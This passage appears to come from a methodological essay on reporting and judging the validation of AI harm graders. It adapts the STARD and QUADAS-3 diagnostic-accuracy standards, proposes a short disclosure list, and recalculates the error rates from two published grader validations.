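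Wei and colleagues met this problem in EU law, which requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation without specifying whether to measure it against illegal content or content that breaks the platform's own rules. They point out that annotators could apply the platform's rules more easily, because platforms have already turned them into guidelines. They studied personal attacks, partly because people identify them consistently. Few kinds of harm in model responses are that easy to recognise, so developers need to write down how to treat partial, vague or useless answers before labelling starts.

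## What a validation report should disclose

A good sampling design helps readers only if they can tell that the researchers used one. Medicine addresses this with reporting guidelines, which list what a study should disclose, and appraisal tools, which help readers judge how far to trust the results. For diagnostic tests, the main reporting guideline is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) and the main appraisal tool is QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies).

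### What STARD covers

STARD first appeared in 2003. The revised version, *STARD 2015*, describes its guiding principle as choosing items that help readers judge a study's potential for bias and whether its findings apply to them. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* lists all 30 items. About half concern selection, and these carry over to graders quite easily.

| Subject | What medical authors should report | Equivalent for a grader |
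|---|---|---|
| Participants | Eligibility criteria; how, where and when the researchers found people; whether they formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | Which models, prompts and dates the responses came from, and how the researchers picked them |
| Reference standard | How it worked, why the researchers chose it, and whether its assessors knew the test result | The annotators' instructions, and whether they saw the grader's verdict |
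| Indeterminate and missing results | How the researchers handled them | Disputed labels and failed or blocked verdicts |
| Flow diagram | How many people reached each stage | How many responses the researchers generated, filtered, sampled, labelled and dropped |
| Mix of cases | Severity among the sick, other diagnoses among the rest | How many responses were borderline |
| Results | Test results cross-tabulated against the reference standard; accuracy with confidence intervals | The two-by-two table; error rates with confidence intervals |

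The flow diagram shows selection especially clearly. If a developer discarded 80% of the borderline responses in the invented population, the diagram would show a box of 1,680 excluded responses. If reviewers labelled only flagged responses, one branch would end with 8,873 unlabelled responses.

STARD-AI, an extension for AI systems, came out in September 2025. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, which added or changed 18 items (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Several of these matter for graders. *The STARD-AI checklist* covers who annotated the data, how experienced they were, and whether the distribution of the target condition in the dataset matches what one would expect where people will use the test. It also separates excluding participants from excluding data,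 which for a grader is the difference between dropping a prompt and dropping one awkward response to it.

Researchers have already used the list outside medicine. *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of software that detects AI-written text, maps its protocol to all 40 STARD-AI items. It marks disease severity as not applicable, but a study of harm graders should keep that item, because severity largely determines how often a grader is right.

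Both versions of STARD require authors to disclose whether the sample was consecutive, random or a convenience series, but not each item's chance of selection, which readers of a grader's validation report need to reweight the results.

### How QUADAS-3 judges a result

A study that compared the sickest patients with healthy volunteers can still follow STARD fully, as long as it reports that it did so. QUADAS-3, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published in February 2026, is a tool for judging how much that comparison matters. *QUADAS-3 Explanation and Elaboration* (2026) is written for systematic reviewers, but anyone choosing a grader has much the same task.

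The reviewer first defines the question and then describes an "ideal test accuracy trial" that would answer it. For a grader that will monitor a chatbot, the ideal trial might take a random sample of the chatbot's responses, run a fixed version of the grader with a fixed threshold, and have annotators label every sampled response without seeing the grader's verdicts. The ideal trial gives the reviewer something definite to compare the real study with, even if it would be too expensive to run.

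The comparison covers four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. In the first three, the reviewer judges applicability as well as bias. For example, a random sample of answers to harmful prompts can give an unbiased estimate of sensitivity for red-teaming but a poor one for ordinary traffic. The analysis domain replaces an older one called "flow and timing".

Reviewers also now rate each estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. This suits grader studies. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Its estimate of StrongREJECT's precision would have a much lower risk of bias than its estimates of the other graders' accuracy, so a single rating for the paper would be wrong for one or the other.

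*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, an early use of the tool, reviewed studies of a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancers. The reviewers judged 20 of 28 estimates to be at high risk of bias because of how the studies chose participants. Their main concerns were familiar ones, including groups enriched with a known genotype, selective use of the reference standard, and the exclusion of equivocal results.

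### Whether reporting guidelines change what people report

Evaluations of the 2003 version of STARD found an average gain of 1.4 reported items per study, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.2. A later study looked at one journal more closely. *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017, and Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, compared 42 of its studies from 2015 with 72 from 2019. The average rose from 15.1 to 16.3 out of 29 items. The items most relevant to selection had mixed results:

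| Reported item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 21% | 50% |
| Consecutive, random or convenience series | 45% | 54% |
| Whether reference assessors knew the test result | 21% | 26% |
| Cross-tabulation of results | 10% | 19% |
| Handling of missing data | 29% | 25% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 17% | 6% |

The drop in the last row, from seven studies to four, could easily be chance. Even so, four in five papers in 2019 lacked the basic two-by-two table.

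Making the guideline compulsory may work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved* examined 66 studies from before and after the journal *Radiology* made STARD mandatory, and found that total scores clearly improved. The median score was 18.5 of 29 items. Cross-tabulations and the handling of indeterminate results were still among the weak points.

None of this proves that the guidelines caused the gains, since reporting may have been improving anyway. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that adherence rose after 2003 for MRI (65% to 74%) and CT (62% to 79%) but stayed at about 72% for SPECT, an older kind of heart scan. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* describes an earlier review of nine guidelines that reached no firm conclusion about whether a journal's endorsement makes reports more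 complete.

Many researchers also ignore the guidelines. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that only 5 of 74 ultrasound studies cited STARD in their methods, although the average study reported about two-thirds of the items. In *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies*, the average study adequately reported 11.5 of 34 items and sub-items. A similar list for graders would probably improve reporting modestly, and more if conferences or journals required the two-by-two table.

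### Guidance written for AI graders

Guidance specific to AI graders focuses more on the annotators than on the items they label. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 medical studies that used a language model as a grader. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three experts. Only 13 of the 49 tested the grader for any kind of bias.

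The proposed MedJUDGE framework sets requirements that become stricter as the risk to patients rises. For example, reversing the order of the answers should change scores by less than 5%, and a team should keep adding experts until each new one changes the agreement statistic by less than 0.05. The framework also recommends measuring how well experts agree with each other before comparing them with the grader, and recording the exact model version, access date and settings.

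MedJUDGE's table of requirements has no entry for how a developer chooses the validation items. The closest requirement is a test on known errors of varying severity, which is separate from the expert review. A developer could recruit specialists from several hospitals, as MedJUDGE requires for high-risk uses, and give them only clear cases.

### A disclosure list for graders

Combining the medical standards with the sampling designs described earlier gives a fairly short list:

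- **Grader:** the model version, instruction, settings and threshold, and which labelled items the developer used to tune them.
- **Target population:** the models, prompts, attacks and dates that the results are meant to cover.
- **Sampling:** the pool from which the researchers drew responses, its size, any groups they divided it into, and the chance of selection in each group.
- **Exclusions:** how many responses the researchers dropped at each stage and why, with the grader's verdicts on them where it gave any.
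- **Labels:** the written definition of harm, who the annotators were, what they could see, how many labelled each response, how often they disagreed, and how the researchers settled it.
- **Counts:** the grader's verdicts against the human labels for each sampling group, and for each model or attack that the study compares.
- **Results:** raw and weighted error rates, with confidence intervals.

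The last two items need the most explanation. Suppose a developer checks the invented grader with 1,000 labels, using the design that samples heavily just below the threshold. A typical result would be:

| Sampling group | Responses in pool | Labelled | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,127 | 200 | 133 | 67 |
| Unflagged, just below the threshold | 1,500 | 400 | 53 | 347 |
| Other unflagged | 7,373 | 400 | 3 | 397 |

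A reader can calculate everything else from these twelve numbers:

| Measure | Raw | Weighted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.4% | 74.7% (69–81%) |
| Specificity | 91.7% | 95.8% (95–97%) |
| Precision | 66.5% | 66.5% (60–73%) |
| Harm rate | 18.9% | 10.0% (9–11%) |

The weighted column is the one to use, but the raw column is worth printing too. A large gap between the two shows that the result depends on the weights, and the counts show where it is fragile, as with the three heavily weighted misses in the bottom group.

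### A false negative rate with the wrong denominator

Two recent validations show how much a reader can recover when a report gives only part of this information. In the first, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (December 2025), Said and Sani sent harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, varying the tense of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 responses and flagged 64.8% of them as unsafe.

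Two experts labelled 270 of the responses. Said and Sani report 86.7% agreement (234 of 270), a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. They interpret the false negative rate to mean that the grader misses one violation in ten.

Those last two rates don't have their usual meaning. The paper attributes the 9.6% to 26 missed responses, and 26 is 9.6% of all 270. Similarly, 3.7% of 270 is 10, and 26 and 10 together account for all 36 disagreements. A false negative rate should divide the misses by the harmful responses only. With 10 false flags, a precision of 94.4% implies between 167 and 170 correct flags. Using 167, the table is:

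| | Harmful (human label) | Safe (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The grader missed 26 of 193 harmful responses, or 13.5%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 19%. It wrongly flagged 10 of 77 safe responses, or 13.0%, more than three times the published rate. Using 170 correct flags instead of 167 changes each rate by half a percentage point or less.

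Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between the two experts, but the kappa between the grader and the human labels in this table is also 0.692. That could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that they mislabelled the grader's kappa as the experts', in which case we don't know how well the experts agreed with each other.

The denominators also affect the conclusions. Because misses outnumbered false flags, Said and Sani describe their attack success rates as conservative lower bounds. This is true of the overall rate, which the Rogan–Gladen correction raises from 64.8% to about 70%. But a grader with these error rates overstates harm whenever the true rate is below 49%. Their grader flagged 23% of Claude's responses to future-tense requests in Hausa, the safest combination in the study, and the same correction lowers that to about 14%.

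That calculation assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often in both languages and on all three models. A table for each model would have helped check this, especially since Said and Sani suspect the grader of favouring its own family. On a subset of 150 responses, the grader rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them as safe. If the subset had 50 responses from each model, the gap is only four responses. The experts' labels, roughly 90 per model if they were split evenly, would have been better evidence.

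The sampling looks sound. The grader had flagged 65.6% of the sample, almost the same share as in the full set, so weighting by verdict would change little. Said and Sani call the sample stratified but don't list the strata. They also don't say whether the experts saw the grader's verdicts or how they combined two experts' labels into one.

### High agreement on the safe labels

The second validation comes from a June 2026 paper on training safer models. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, used GPT-4o to grade responses, and three of the authors checked 76 that it had labelled safe and 76 that it had labelled unsafe. Their main text gives the agreement on safe labels as 98.2%. It describes GPT-4o as stricter than people on the unsafe ones, but the figures for those are in an appendix:

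| Annotator | Harmful among 76 unflagged | Safe among 76 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 |

On average, the annotators agreed with 88% of the grader's flags, and individual annotators ranged from 80% to 93%. This agreement rate is the grader's precision.

The 98.2% is the share of unflagged responses that are safe, though it is easy to misread as a sensitivity or a specificity. This share is high for almost any grader when harm is rare. In the invented population, it is 97.2% even though the grader misses a quarter of the harmful responses. Calculating sensitivity from it requires the flag rate of the pool the sample came from, and Hashemzadeh and colleagues don't specify which models wrote the 152 responses.

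The grader's estimated accuracy depends heavily on which model the sample represents. GPT-4o flagged about 9% of responses from the safest model and 83% of those from the original model. If the sample represents the safest model, sensitivity would be 84% based on the average counts, 100% based on annotator 2's labels, and 67% based on annotator 3's. If it represents the original model, the average counts would give a sensitivity of over 99% but a specificity of only 64%.

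Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a conservative grader because false flags outnumber misses in their sample, but half of that sample was flagged. Few of the safest model's responses are flagged, so if the grader got the same shares of flagged and unflagged responses wrong there, misses would slightly outnumber false flags. The grader would then understate that model's harm rate by about half a percentage point and overstate the original model's by nearly ten, and the measured improvement would shrink from 73 points to about 63. That is still a very large improvement, and 63 is only a rough estimate because the shares probably differ between the two models.

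The report is otherwise more informative than many. It gives each annotator's counts separately and discloses that the annotators were authors. Annotators could skip distressing examples, which could have removed the most harmful responses, but the full counts of 76 indicate that nobody did. The report omits only the source of the sample, which it could have stated in one sentence.

### Burden, and good reports of weak studies

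*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use, along with the risk that AI will change faster than the checklist. A small team that labelled 150 responses to support one paragraph of a paper can't reasonably work through STARD-AI's 40 items, many of which concern patients and clinics.

Most items on the list for graders take little work to report because the researchers already have the information. Said and Sani, for example, must have had the four counts before they could calculate their percentages. Collecting enough labels to report separate results for each model takes much more work, but researchers running a small study can just say they didn't do it.

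A more serious objection is that disclosure doesn't improve a bad design. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that it follows the core principles of STARD-AI, and it compared 25 patients with one kind of liver cancer to 25 with another. One of these cancers is several times more common in practice, so predictive values from equal groups don't carry over to a clinic. In the *European Radiology* sample, case–control studies reported 15.0 STARD items on average and cohort studies 16.1, a difference that could be due to chance, so a high STARD score is weak evidence of a good design.

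But readers of the liver cancer study can at least see that the groups were equal and discount the predictive values accordingly. Blank entries can also be informative. The completed STARD-AI checklist quoted above has nothing on the lines for intended sample size and error analysis, so readers know to be careful about both.

Authors may also treat a completed form as proof of quality. A short list based on counts is harder to misuse this way than a long one based on yes-or-no statements, because anyone can recalculate the results. A paper with room for only one item should include the table of counts for each sampling group, with the size of each group in the pool.
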